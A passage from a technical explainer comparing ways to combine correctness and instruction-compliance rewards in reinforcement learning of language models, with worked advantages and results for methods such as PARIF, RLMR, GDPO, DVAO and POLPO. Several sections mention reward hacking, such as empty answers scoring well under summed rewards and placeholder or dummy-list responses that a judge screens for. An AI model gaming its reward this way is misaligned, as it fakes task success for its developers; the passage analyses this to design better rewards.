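All three rules favour A, but they differ on B and D. The sum pushes neither up nor down. The product pushes both down as strongly as it does E, although B's arithmetic is right. The conditional bonus pushes B up and D down.

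Now suppose the model never writes rollout A and produces a second rollout like E instead.

| Rollout | Sum | Product | Conditional bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: correct only | 1 → +1 | 0 → 0 | 1 → +1.73 |
| D: compliant only | 1 → +1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → −0.58 |
| E: neither (two rollouts) | 0 → −1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → −0.58 |

The product teaches nothing here, because every reward is 0. The sum reinforces both half-successes, and the conditional bonus reinforces only the correct answer.

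The rules also differ in how their average reward depends on joint success. In the earlier example of a model that is correct on 60% of prompts and compliant on 50%, the joint success rate could be 10%, 30% or 50%. The average sum is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 in all three cases, so it includes no extra reward for succeeding at both on the same response. The average product equals the joint success rate. The average conditional bonus reward is 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85, so it increases with joint success, though less steeply than the product.

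### When each rule fits

Adding the correctness and compliance rewards works best when responses that satisfy both are too rare to learn from, or when a response that satisfies only one is still useful to the user. It also works when the required format is the same for every prompt, as with the tags in *DeepSeek-R1*. *CURE-Med* (2026) combines weighted rewards for clinical correctness, answering in the language of the question, and using the required tags. Once every rollout uses the tags, the format term adds the same amount to each reward, so it has no effect on the advantages.

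Users' constraints change from prompt to prompt, so the model may never master them in this way. On a problem the model can't solve, every rollout has c = 0, so the sum depends only on compliance. An empty answer such as "That is the total" would earn as much as a serious attempt that follows the constraints, and more than a serious attempt that breaks a no-comma rule once. Training on many such problems would lead the model back to the empty answers described in the previous section.

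The product suits a user who needs both correctness and compliance, provided the model already achieves both together often enough. Suppose it solves 20% of problems and complies on 25%, independently, so 5% of its rollouts do both. In a group of 16, the chance that no rollout does both is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%, and such groups provide no learning signal under the product. The chance that no rollout is correct is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, so the conditional bonus still provides a signal in nearly every group.

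The conditional bonus suits tasks where a wrong answer is useless however well it follows the constraints. It also helps when the model solves a problem on every attempt. A correctness reward alone would then give every rollout an advantage of 0, but the bonus still favors the solutions that comply. *ReCode* (2025) applies the same idea to programming. A learned model scores the reasoning behind each program, and the score counts only if the program works. Otherwise the model could earn more reward for its reasoning without writing better code.

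*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that giving one objective a larger weight often fails to prioritise it when another is much easier, because the model tends to improve on the easier one regardless of the weights. Rewarding the easier objective only after the model had met the harder one gave better results on the prioritised objective and made the effect of the weights more predictable. When the problem is harder than the constraints, this favours rewarding compliance only if the answer is correct. For school arithmetic with five awkward constraints, multiplying the two rewards would probably work better, because most answers would be correct anyway.

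The size of the bonus matters too. If c̄ is the share of a group that is correct and j is the share that is both correct and compliant, the average reward with a bonus of b is c̄ + bj. A correct rollout that breaks a constraint earns 1, so it has a positive advantage only if:

b < (1 − c̄) / j

In the first group above, the limit is (1 − 0.5) / 0.25 = 2, so a half-point bonus still reinforces B. If 80% of a group is correct and 50% is both correct and compliant, the limit falls to (1 − 0.8) / 0.5 = 0.4, and the same bonus makes correct but non-compliant rollouts less likely. The rule therefore becomes stricter as the model improves, even though the reward weights stay the same.

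Some developers use a much larger bonus. *StructReward* (2026), a method for reasoning about images and text, gives 0.25 for a correct answer and, only if the answer is correct, up to 0.75 more for matching reference reasoning steps, which corresponds to b = 3. In the first group above, a bonus this large would push B down, much as the product does.

### PARIF's first stage

*PARIF* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the compliance reward by correctness throughout training. It first trains a reasoning model on general requests with constraints attached, then adds mathematics. The full method uses 26,000 prompts and was tested on three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

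The first stage uses 16,000 prompts with only hard constraints. The team started with 108 constraint templates and had a language model write a checking function for each. Another model filled in the templates to suit each request and checked whether the constraints contradicted it. As in VerIF, the team based length limits on the length of a sample response.

In a group of G rollouts, the weight of constraint i depends on how many rollouts meet it:

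λᵢ = 1 − (0.3 / G) × (number of rollouts that meet constraint i)

The weight is 1.0 if no rollout meets the constraint and falls to 0.7 if all of them do. If a prompt has m constraints, the reward for a response y is:

r(y) = Cor(y) × (1/m) × Σ λᵢ × Check(y, cᵢ)

Check is 1 if the response meets the constraint and 0 otherwise. Cor is a correctness score for requests with no reference answer. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, first checks the response for eight signs of reward hacking, such as unfilled placeholders or lists of dummy entries. If it finds any, Cor is 0. Otherwise, the judge scores the response from 0 to 1 against the request without its constraints.

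Suppose 14 of 16 rollouts follow a comma ban and four end with the required phrase. The comma ban then has a weight of 1 − 0.3 × 14/16 = 0.74, and the same formula gives the phrase a weight of 0.93. If Cor is 1, a rollout that meets only the comma ban earns 0.37, one that meets only the phrase requirement earns 0.46, and one that meets both earns 0.83. Cor multiplies the whole amount, so a response that says nothing useful should earn close to 0 even if it meets both constraints.

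These weights favour rare constraints only mildly. The scarcity reward in *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* would give the same two constraints weights of 0.125 and 0.75. But those weights fall to 0 once every rollout complies. If they were multiplied by Cor, the reward would then carry no signal about correctness. PARIF avoids this with its lower limit of 0.7. When every rollout meets every constraint, the reward is 0.7 × Cor, so the model can still learn to give better answers.

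The judge that checks for reward hacking is given only the response, so it could mistake compliance for hacking. For example, IFEval includes a constraint that requires placeholders in square brackets, and a response that obeys it could look like an unfinished template. PARIF's eight patterns are part of the reward, so they can't serve as an independent test after training, unlike Guo and colleagues' trap instructions.

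### PARIF's second stage

The second stage uses 5,000 maths problems and 5,000 general requests that each have at least one soft constraint. Each maths problem has one hard constraint. Some of these constraints closely resemble those in the printer prompt, such as one that forbids commas as thousands separators and another that requires a fixed closing phrase. The team left out length limits and other constraints that didn't suit mathematics.

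The reward is now Cor multiplied by every check, so a response that misses one constraint gets 0 instead of partial credit. For maths problems, Cor is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so the reward is exactly the product rule. With only one constraint per problem, a model that can solve the problem should fairly often get the answer right and meet the constraint.

Mu and colleagues also reward reasoning that leads consistently to the answer. A model's reasoning trace may call for writing 1350 without a comma, but its answer may still contain "1,350". To detect such mismatches, they run the finished response through the model again and compute the probability of each answer token, given the prompt and the reasoning. The average of these probabilities is the consistency score.

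The answer and the reasoning then receive separate rewards:

- Answer reward: r
- Reasoning reward: r × consistency score

The program computes an advantage for each part and applies it only to the tokens in that part. Suppose two of four rollouts succeed, with consistency scores of 0.95 and 0.80. All the answer rewards are 1 or 0, so the successful answers both have an advantage of +1. The reasoning rewards are 0.95, 0.80, 0 and 0, which give the successful traces advantages of +1.16 and +0.82. (Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, divide credit more finely, by estimating how relevant each token is to each reward.)

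To test the score, the team sampled 64 responses per problem and swapped the answers between reasoning traces. For Qwen3-8B, the swap lowered the average score from 0.92 to 0.75 on AIME 2025 problems and from 0.91 to 0.80 on IFBench prompts. The score evidently depends on whether an answer fits its reasoning. But it is also high for any predictable text. This is a concern because directly rewarding average likelihood led to repetition in the experiments on CALIF.

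Mu and colleagues argue that the model can't gain reward just by raising its consistency score, because a failed response gets no reward however consistent it is. That argument doesn't cover groups in which every rollout succeeds. If four successful rollouts have scores of 0.92, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.90, the reasoning advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a difference of 0.02 into a full-strength update that rewards only predictability. A KL penalty and a small bonus for varied reasoning limit the effect, and the team reports no rapid rise in the score during training.

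### What PARIF gained

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The FollowBench score is the share of constraints met, the IFBench score is strict per-prompt accuracy, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The AIME score is an average over 16 attempts at each problem.

| Training | FollowBench | IFBench | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.22 | 31.01 | 74.32 | 51.38 | 55.5 |
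| First stage only | 67.11 | 35.03 | 68.43 | 55.78 | 56.6 |
| Both stages | 69.16 | 39.12 | 74.50 | 56.81 | 59.9 |
| Second stage only | 64.98 | 33.33 | 75.63 | 53.61 | 56.9 |
| Both stages, no consistency score | 67.87 | 40.48 | 71.25 | 54.76 | 58.6 |

Training on constraints alone lowered the AIME 2024 score by almost six points, and the second stage brought it back to its starting level. The IFBench score improved in both stages. The AIME 2025 score fell from 67.29 to 60.10, then recovered to only 65.13. On AIME 2025, the trained model outscored the original only when allowed more than eight attempts per problem.

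The other two models also lost some accuracy on both AIME tests in the first stage, though the smallest lost less than two points. Responses also became shorter, which Mu and colleagues attribute to the general requests needing less exploration than mathematics. But a loss isn't inevitable. In the same evaluation, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 54.38 on AIME 2024 before training, 55.60 after training with VerIF's compliance reward, and 49.16 after PARIF's first stage.

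Skipping the first stage gave the best AIME 2024 score but a much smaller gain on IFBench. The team takes this as evidence that the model must learn to reason about constraints before the second stage can help. But skipping the stage also removed 16,000 of the 26,000 prompts, including most of the constraint training. Separating the benefit of the order from the benefit of more data would require a run that mixed all the prompts.

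The evidence for the consistency score is weaker than Mu and colleagues suggest. They report an average of 56.36 for the run without it, 3.6 points below the full method. But the four scores in that row average 58.59, which reduces the gap to 1.3 points. On IFBench, the run without the consistency score did better by four prompts out of 294. Its AIME 2024 score was 3.25 points lower, but AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. A developer could reasonably start with the ordinary product reward and add the consistency score later.

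The choice of judge seems to matter less than one might expect. Replacing Qwen3-32B with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the judge gave 37.07 on IFBench and 72.50 on AIME 2024, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave 39.46 and 73.33. Supervised fine-tuning hurt AIME 2024 performance far more. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a 235-billion-parameter model's responses to the same prompts raised IFBench to 37.07 but lowered AIME 2024 to 53.96.

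PARIF's second stage trains directly on maths problems with constraints, but the published tests score maths and constraints separately, so it is unclear how much the joint success rate improved. MathIF would be a natural test of this.

### Making every violation count against a rollout

PARIF puts correctness first, but some tasks need to put compliance first. If a user asks for an advertising slogan of no more than 15 words, a 16-word slogan is unusable even if it is slightly better written. *RLMR*, by Liao, Zhang and colleagues, introduces a reward for creative writing that gives a negative advantage to every response that breaks a constraint.

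A learned reward model scores the writing in each rollout. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, decides whether the rollout meets all the constraints. Every rollout that breaks one loses the same penalty δ, which the program recalculates for each group:

δ = (n × r_max + n × γ − Σ rᵢ) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of rollouts, k is the number that break a constraint, r_max is the highest writing score among those k, and Σ rᵢ is the total of the original scores. The formula puts the best-written of those k rollouts γ below the group's new average. The team usually set γ to 0.5.

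In the paper's example, γ is 1 and three rollouts have writing scores of 8, 8 and 3. Only the second breaks a constraint, so its penalty is (3 × 8 + 3 × 1 − 19) / (3 − 1) = 4. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, with an average of 5. The penalty changes the first rollout's advantage from +0.71 to +1.39 and the second's from +0.71 to −0.46.

If every rollout breaks a constraint, n − k is 0 and the formula has no solution. The program discards these groups, along with groups whose scores are all very high or all very low, and samples new prompts in their place.

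| Reward for Qwen2.5-32B | WritingBench (out of 10) | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 74.78 | 83.36 |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 68.42 | 80.41 |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 83.94 | 82.77 |
| Equal fixed weights | 7.13 | 73.91 | 84.04 |
| RLMR without discarding groups | 7.34 | 77.83 | 87.14 |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.04 | 86.65 |

Training on either score alone lowered the other. When the reward covered only the writing, responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, which made length limits harder to meet. Across four models, RLMR scored higher than equal fixed weights on every test except ComplexBench for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where RLMR scored 52.35 and equal weights scored 53.91.

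If the run with fixed weights didn't also discard uninformative groups, discarding them produced most of the improvement in writing. The new penalty alone raised the WritingBench score from 7.13 to 7.34, and discarding groups raised it to 7.93. The penalty made a clearer difference to compliance. Human reviewers preferred RLMR over equal weights in 33.5% of comparisons and over the writing-only reward in 45.5%; the rest were ties or losses. The abstract reports a win rate of 72.75% in manual comparisons, but the body of the paper doesn't explain this figure.

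RLMR's priorities would be wrong for mathematics. If correctness replaced the writing score in the first printer group, with γ at 0.5, the advantages would be +1.34 for A, −0.45 for B, +0.45 for D and −1.34 for E. D, which is wrong but compliant, would therefore do better than B, which is correct but contains a comma. In the second group, where no rollout is both correct and compliant, D would have an advantage of +1.70 and every other rollout would have a negative one.

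This follows from the guarantee. If all the violations are below average, a group's only compliant rollout must be above average, however bad it is. For mathematics, reversing the roles would avoid the problem, with the program penalising wrong answers and using compliance as the quality score. This would give B +0.45 and D −0.45 in the first group and, unlike the conditional bonus, would still distinguish D from E. Liao and colleagues didn't test it.

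### Changing the weights during training

RLMR recalculates its penalty for each group. Other methods change the weights over the course of training, usually because models learn some objectives faster than others. If the weights are fixed, part of each update still goes to a reward the model has already mastered.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also gives a theoretical argument against fixed weights. Suppose training could produce three models. One is correct on 90% of prompts and compliant on 30%, another is correct on 30% and compliant on 90%, and the third scores 55% on both. No weighted sum ranks the balanced model first. With a weight of w on correctness and 1 − w on compliance, the specialised models score 0.3 + 0.6w and 0.9 − 0.6w. At least one of these scores is always 0.6 or more, while the balanced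 model always scores 0.55.

The argument is weaker for language models because they sample their responses. A model that behaved like each specialist half the time would average 60% on both objectives and beat the balanced model. But if correctness and compliance were independent within each specialist, only 27% of its responses would achieve both, compared with about 30% for the balanced model. When the user needs both, this is a reason to reward joint success directly, which changing the weights in a summed reward doesn't do.

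Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with three rewards, each worth 0 or 1. One was for a correct answer, one for a response shorter than the average of earlier ones, and one for clarity, which a program judged by looking for steps marked with words such as "first" and "second". The last two resemble hard constraints, except that the developer set them and used the same ones for every prompt.

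Their simpler method keeps the chosen weights but multiplies all rewards by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest version of the model achieves a new best trade-off on validation problems. This shouldn't affect standard GRPO, which cancels out the overall size of the rewards by dividing by their standard deviation. Even so, accuracy in one pair of GRPO runs was 83.2% with fixed weights and 85.0% with the method. That difference is probably noise, unless the team used a version of GRPO without the division. The factor does affect the other two algorithms they tested, which don't normalise rewards in this way.

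Their second method changes the weight on each objective during training. At each step, it computes a gradient for each objective, which is the direction to move the model's parameters to improve that objective. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points in a similar direction to the others. The weight on short responses soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy.

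The table compares this method with fixed weights under GRPO. The two set-ups use different learning-rate schedules and clipping. Each number is an average over the model versions with the best trade-offs.

| Set-up | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fixed, favouring accuracy | 83.2% | 701 | 96.2% |
| First | Fixed, equal | 83.2% | 687 | 93.5% |
| First | Fixed, favouring short and clear responses | 83.7% | 650 | 97.0% |
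| Second | Fixed, favouring accuracy | 83.6% | 831 | 94.8% |
| Second | Fixed, equal | 83.0% | 861 | 96.0% |
| Second | Fixed, favouring short and clear responses | 83.5% | 842 | 95.0% |
| Second | Adaptive, based on gradients | 83.6% | 650 | 98.0% |

In the second set-up, adaptive weights shortened responses by more than a fifth without reducing accuracy. But fixed weights in the first set-up did about as well, so it is hard to separate the benefit of adapting the weights from the effect of the training settings. The adaptive runs also took about 24 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 14 hours for the simpler method.

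Another approach takes less compute and adjusts the weights according to how much each reward varies. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) divides each reward's standard deviation across the batch by its mean, and weights the reward in proportion to this ratio. For a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the ratio is √((1 − p)/p). If the model solves 20% of problems and follows the instructions on 80%, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, so correctness gets 80% of the weight. The formula could also give a very large weight to a reward that the model rarely earns, even when the cause is a broken verifier.

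The gains were small. On a tool-calling test, replacing fixed weights with this method under GRPO raised accuracy from 32.55% to 33.53% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 36.27% to 36.35% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Gradient-based weights lowered the larger model's accuracy to 35.60%. *JudgePanel* (2026) also reports better results with adaptive weights, but for training a judge model.

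Adaptive weights also did little for models in which the objectives conflicted. When Lu and colleagues tried their methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, accuracy consistently fell as responses became shorter.

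## Computing advantages from several rewards

When each rollout has a correctness reward and a compliance reward, the training program can add them and normalise the total against the group, or normalise each reward and then add them. The rewards are usually added first, which can erase the difference between passing one check and passing two.

The smallest example has two rollouts and two pass-or-fail checks. Suppose the first rollout fails both checks. If the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the second passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean and standard deviation of 1, and the advantages are again −1 and +1.

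| Checks the second rollout passes | Totals | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| Both | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |

Normalising each reward first preserves the difference, because each check that separates the two rollouts contributes its own −1 and +1.

### GDPO

Liu and colleagues, at NVIDIA, turned this into a training method in January 2026. Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO) has three steps:

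1. For each prompt, normalise each reward separately across the group.
2. Add each rollout's normalised rewards, with weights if some objectives matter more.
3. Normalise the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

Because each group's sums already average 0, the third step only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so a win on both checks still counts twice as much as a win on one.

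In larger groups, the order of operations can also change which rollouts get higher advantages. In the printer group from the first section, A was correct and compliant, B and C were correct but broke a constraint, and D was compliant but wrong.

| Rollout | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct and compliant | +1.73 | +1.58 |
| B and C: correct only | −0.58 | −0.42 |
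| D: compliant only | −0.58 | −0.73 |

Adding the rewards before normalising gives B, C and D the same advantage. Normalising each reward before adding ranks D last, because wrong answers are rarer than violations in this group and a rare failure gets a large negative advantage. If the group had two rollouts like D and only one like B, B would rank last instead. GDPO therefore makes finer distinctions, but some of them depend on how often each failure occurs in the group rather than on the developer's priorities.

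Normalising each reward separately also removes differences in scale. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling test, the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 and the format reward is 0 or 1. If the program adds them before normalising, the correctness reward can easily outweigh the format reward.

Skipping the division by the standard deviation, as some versions of GRPO do, would also give totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) different advantages. But in the tool-calling test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way never learned the required format and scored 0% on it.

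### What GDPO gained

The tool-calling runs trained two Qwen2.5 models to call external software in a fixed format. The maths runs rewarded a correct answer and a response of at most 4,000 tokens. In the table, GRPO means adding the rewards before computing advantages.

| Test and model | Measure | Before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.88% | 30.18% | 32.81% |
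| | Correct format | 4.74% | 76.33% | 80.66% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy | 31.90% | 39.20% | 40.87% |
| | Correct format | 58.37% | 81.64% | 82.23% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
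| | Over the length limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Across five maths tests and three models, training with GDPO led to fewer overlong responses than training with GRPO in all 15 comparisons, and to higher accuracy in 10. The tool-calling results are the most reliable of these because they are averages over five training runs.

In coding, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of tests its program passed and, if the program was fully correct, for keeping the response within the length limit. GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had similar pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses on all four. Adding the third reward also lowered GDPO's pass rate on one benchmark, from 48.4% to 45.1%.

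### When one reward is easier

GDPO doesn't stop a model from learning the easy objective first. In the maths runs, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under both GDPO and GRPO, while its correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered and kept rising under GDPO, but under GRPO it started falling again after about 400 steps.

Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the length limit on AIME. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the constraint. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend the conditional bonus from the previous section, set to 1 here.

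With this change, GDPO's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, although 12.3% of responses now exceeded the limit. GRPO with the same reward reached 53.3% accuracy, and 29.2% of its responses exceeded the limit. Changing the reward raised GDPO's accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with the 2.9 points gained from changing the normalisation under the original reward.

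### Rewards with few possible values

Compliance rewards often take only a few values, since a prompt with five constraints allows only six different shares. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, identify three faults in GRPO's normalisation that become common with such rewards:

- **Small differences become large advantages.** If seven of eight rollouts meet all five constraints and one misses a single constraint, the rewards are 1 and 0.8. The advantages are +0.38 and −2.65, exactly as if the eighth rollout had missed all five.
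- **The overall level disappears.** Rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 give the same advantages as rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0.
- **Equal rewards give no signal.** This applies even when rollouts miss different constraints, as long as they all miss the same number.

GDPO helps with the third fault when rollouts miss different constraints, some less often than others. It doesn't help with the first fault, because when nearly every rollout passes a check, GDPO still gives the one that fails a large negative advantage.

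MDP-GRPO changes both the sampling and the advantages. It samples the rollouts in a group at different temperatures (for example 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0), which makes identical results less likely. It also adds a second advantage that doesn't depend on the group. For a prompt with C constraints and a rollout that meets a share r of them:

δ = 2√C × (r − 0.5)

With four constraints, δ is +2 if the rollout meets all of them, 0 if it meets half and −2 if it meets none. The program then limits both kinds of advantage to between −2 and 1.25, so failures can count for more than successes. The final advantage is 80% the group-based value and 20% the fixed one. If every rollout fails all four constraints, each gets −0.37 instead of 0.

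The gains over GRPO were small. With eight rollouts per prompt, Gemma-2-2B met every constraint on 64.1% of IFEval prompts, compared with 62.4% under GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B reached 59.8%, compared with 58.5%. According to the abstract, strict compliance rose by up to 5.0% for Llama, but the reported all-constraint scores don't show a gain of that size. Some parts of the method did better alone than together. Gemma reached 65.8% with only the limit on advantages, and Llama reached 62.5% with only the fixed advantage.

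Sampling at several temperatures made more difference for Llama in groups of four, raising the score from 55.0% to 58.4%. Scores on MMLU and ARC, two tests of general knowledge and reasoning, stayed close to GRPO's. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues rewarded only compliance, so it is unclear how the fixed advantage would work for mathematics. If no rollout solves a problem, the fixed advantage would make every attempt less likely without indicating a better one.

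### Weighting by variance

In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise both adding rewards before normalising them and normalising rewards before combining them. They prove that adding first gives advantages at least as large on average as combining normalised rewards with weights that sum to 1, and they argue that larger advantages make training less stable. They criticise combining normalised rewards because its weights stay fixed and it processes each objective independently of the others.

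Their method, Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization (DVAO), normalises each reward separately and then weights it by its standard deviation in the group. If wₖ is the developer's weight for reward k and σₖ is its standard deviation, the new weight is:

w̃ₖ = wₖσₖ / (w₁σ₁ + w₂σ₂ + …)

A reward that varies a lot within the group gets more weight, and one that is the same for every rollout gets none. Suppose one of 16 rollouts is correct and eight follow the instructions. The standard deviations are 0.24 and 0.5, so with equal starting weights, correctness gets about 33% of the weight. SAW, the method from the previous section that divides the standard deviation by the mean, would give correctness about 79%.

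DVAO's weights are less adaptive than they look, because multiplying by σₖ cancels the division by σₖ in the normalisation. What remains is:

A = (total reward − group mean of the total) / (w₁σ₁ + w₂σ₂ + …)

This is the ordinary add-first advantage with a different denominator. In the two-rollout example, DVAO gives −1 and +1 for both sets of totals, so it doesn't recover the information that GDPO preserves. In the printer group, A gets +0.80, and B, C and D tie again at −0.27 each. The new denominator changes how strongly each group counts. The advantages are as large as usual when the rewards rise and fall together, but shrink when the rewards move in opposite directions.

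| Average accuracy / share meeting the length or format rule | Maths, Qwen3-4B-Base | Maths, Qwen3-8B-Base | Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | Tool calling, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.78 / 90.41 | 33.31 / 94.28 | 36.10 / 5.66 | 47.83 / 0.00 |
| Correctness reward only | 39.91 / 77.84 | 52.57 / 63.47 | 36.56 / 5.61 | 52.26 / 0.00 |
| Add, then normalise | 38.99 / 96.39 | 46.26 / 98.71 | 51.02 / 60.48 | 58.38 / 76.42 |
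| Normalise, then add | 38.75 / 96.23 | 45.42 / 98.84 | 53.47 / 64.69 | 44.25 / 68.04 |
| GDPO | 13.41 / 97.81 | 14.69 / 99.99 | 52.73 / 65.88 | 60.13 / 68.12 |
| DVAO | 42.19 / 99.91 | 47.49 / 99.92 | 56.66 / 76.65 | 63.00 / 79.21 |

In all four settings, DVAO was the most accurate of the methods that trained on both rewards. But training on correctness alone was five points more accurate on the larger maths model, which contradicts Jiang and colleagues' claim that DVAO is best on everything.

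GDPO's results are harder to interpret. Its maths accuracy fell to about half the untrained model's, although the "normalise, then add" runs differ from it mainly in lacking the batch step. One possible cause is that most groups become uniform once nearly every response meets the length limit. The batch's standard deviation then shrinks, and dividing by it enlarges the remaining differences. But Liu and colleagues found that some runs failed to converge without the batch step, and on the larger tool-calling model, GDPO did much better than the version without it. These inconsistent results suggest that implementation details or unstable runs matter as much as the formula.

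### Comparing rollouts without weights

Every method so far produces a number that says, for instance, how many broken constraints are as bad as a wrong answer. Yamashita and colleagues avoid this with Pareto dominance. One rollout dominates another if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. Three new answers to the printer prompt show how this works:

| Rollout | Correct | No commas | Ends with the phrase |
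|---|---|---|---|
| X | yes | yes | no |
| Y | yes | no | no |
| Z | no | no | yes |

Response X dominates response Y because both are correct and only X avoids commas. Response Z passes a check that X and Y both fail, but fails one that they both pass, so it neither dominates nor is dominated by either of them. A reward equal to the share of checks passed would rank X above Z and tie Y with Z. An all-or-nothing reward would give all three 0, so X would get no credit for improving on Y.

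Their method, Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO), trains the model to agree with the comparisons that dominance settles. Each rollout y gets a score based on how much more likely the model has become to write it than the reference model:

s(y) = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

An established statistical model, Plackett–Luce, turns the scores into probabilities for complete rankings. It picks the top rollout with probability proportional to eˢ, then picks the next from those remaining in the same way. Three rankings are consistent with X being better than Y: XYZ, XZY and ZXY. Their probabilities add up to:

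e^s(X) / (e^s(X) + e^s(Y))

At the start of training, all scores are 0 and this probability is 0.5. POLPO raises the probability by making X more likely relative to Y. Z's score cancels out, so Z has no effect on the update. The extra calculation took at most about 0.1% of the training step time.

A group provides no signal if no rollout dominates another, which becomes more likely as checks are added. If each rollout has an independent 50% chance of passing each check, one of two rollouts dominates the other in about 62% of cases with two checks, 32% with six and 11% with ten. A group of eight contains 28 pairs, so it would typically still have a few usable comparisons with ten checks. Developers also can't make POLPO prioritize correctness, because it doesn't rank a correct answer that breaks a no-comma rule against a wrong answer that follows it.

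In all five runs on the earlier FizzBuzz task, POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a correct program after sampling about 100,000 programs. GRPO, with the share of tests passed as its reward, reached 90% in only one to three of five runs, depending on the divisors, even after sampling 512,000 programs.

### Joint success on MathIF

Yamashita and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B on maths problems with added constraints and counted how often its MathIF responses were both correct and fully compliant. The table covers the runs in which the model reasoned before answering. The last column is correctness multiplied by compliance, the joint success rate expected if the two were unrelated.

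| Training | Full compliance | Correct | Joint success | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 25.0% | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing | 41.9% | 27.1% | 22.6% | 11.4% |
| GRPO, share of checks passed | 70.5% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 27.4% |
| GDPO | 58.6% | 30.5% | 23.3% | 17.9% |
| GraphDPO | 56.4% | 30.0% | 24.8% | 16.9% |
| DPO on dominating pairs | 72.6% | 40.2% | 31.9% | 29.2% |
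| POLPO | 78.1% | 40.2% | 33.8% | 31.4% |

GraphDPO compares each response with the set of responses it dominates, and the DPO baseline compares them in pairs.

Every method improved correctness, compliance and joint success together. Fu and colleagues' runs rewarded only correctness, so they couldn't test whether rewarding both would improve both. These results are strong evidence that a trade-off between correctness and compliance is avoidable, at least for a small model with plenty of room to improve on both.

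The ranking of the best methods is less certain. Out of 420 prompts, POLPO leads DPO by eight and GRPO rewarded by the share of checks passed by 13. The MathIF scores are reported without the spread across training seeds, so differences this small could easily be noise. POLPO's 44-prompt lead over GDPO is much less likely to be noise.

All-or-nothing GRPO achieved twice the joint success expected from its separate scores, but those scores were low. Its non-compliant responses met only about 8% of their constraints on average, which suggests that many contained no usable answer, perhaps because the reasoning reached the token limit. Some of POLPO's advantage may therefore come from finishing more responses.

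When the model answered without reasoning first, joint success rose from 5.7% to 20.2% with all-or-nothing GRPO, 19.3% with the share of checks passed as the reward, and 21.4% with POLPO. POLPO got fewer problems right than all-or-nothing GRPO (26.9% versus 31.4%) but followed the instructions on more prompts (81.4% versus 55.7%). A developer who cares mostly about correctness would reasonably choose all-or-nothing GRPO in this setting.

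Two other instruction-following tests used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and three training seeds. On IFM5, which uses the training data released with IFBench, POLPO met every constraint on 61.3% of prompts, compared with 61.0% for DPO using dominating pairs and 56.8% for GDPO. On MulDimIF, the scores were 90.1%, 89.0% and 88.6%, in the same order. For instruction following, most of the benefit seems to come from comparing responses by dominance, and the full ranking calculation adds little.

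The ranking calculation mattered more for code. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, Qwen3-0.6B passed every test on 44.7% of problems with POLPO, 39.7% with DPO and 36.5% with GDPO, averaged over three seeds. GDPO also did worse than all-or-nothing GRPO, which scored 41.5%, even though each method used a learning rate chosen on validation problems. GDPO's gains in Liu and colleagues' experiments evidently don't carry over to every task.

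### When a combined reward lowers an objective

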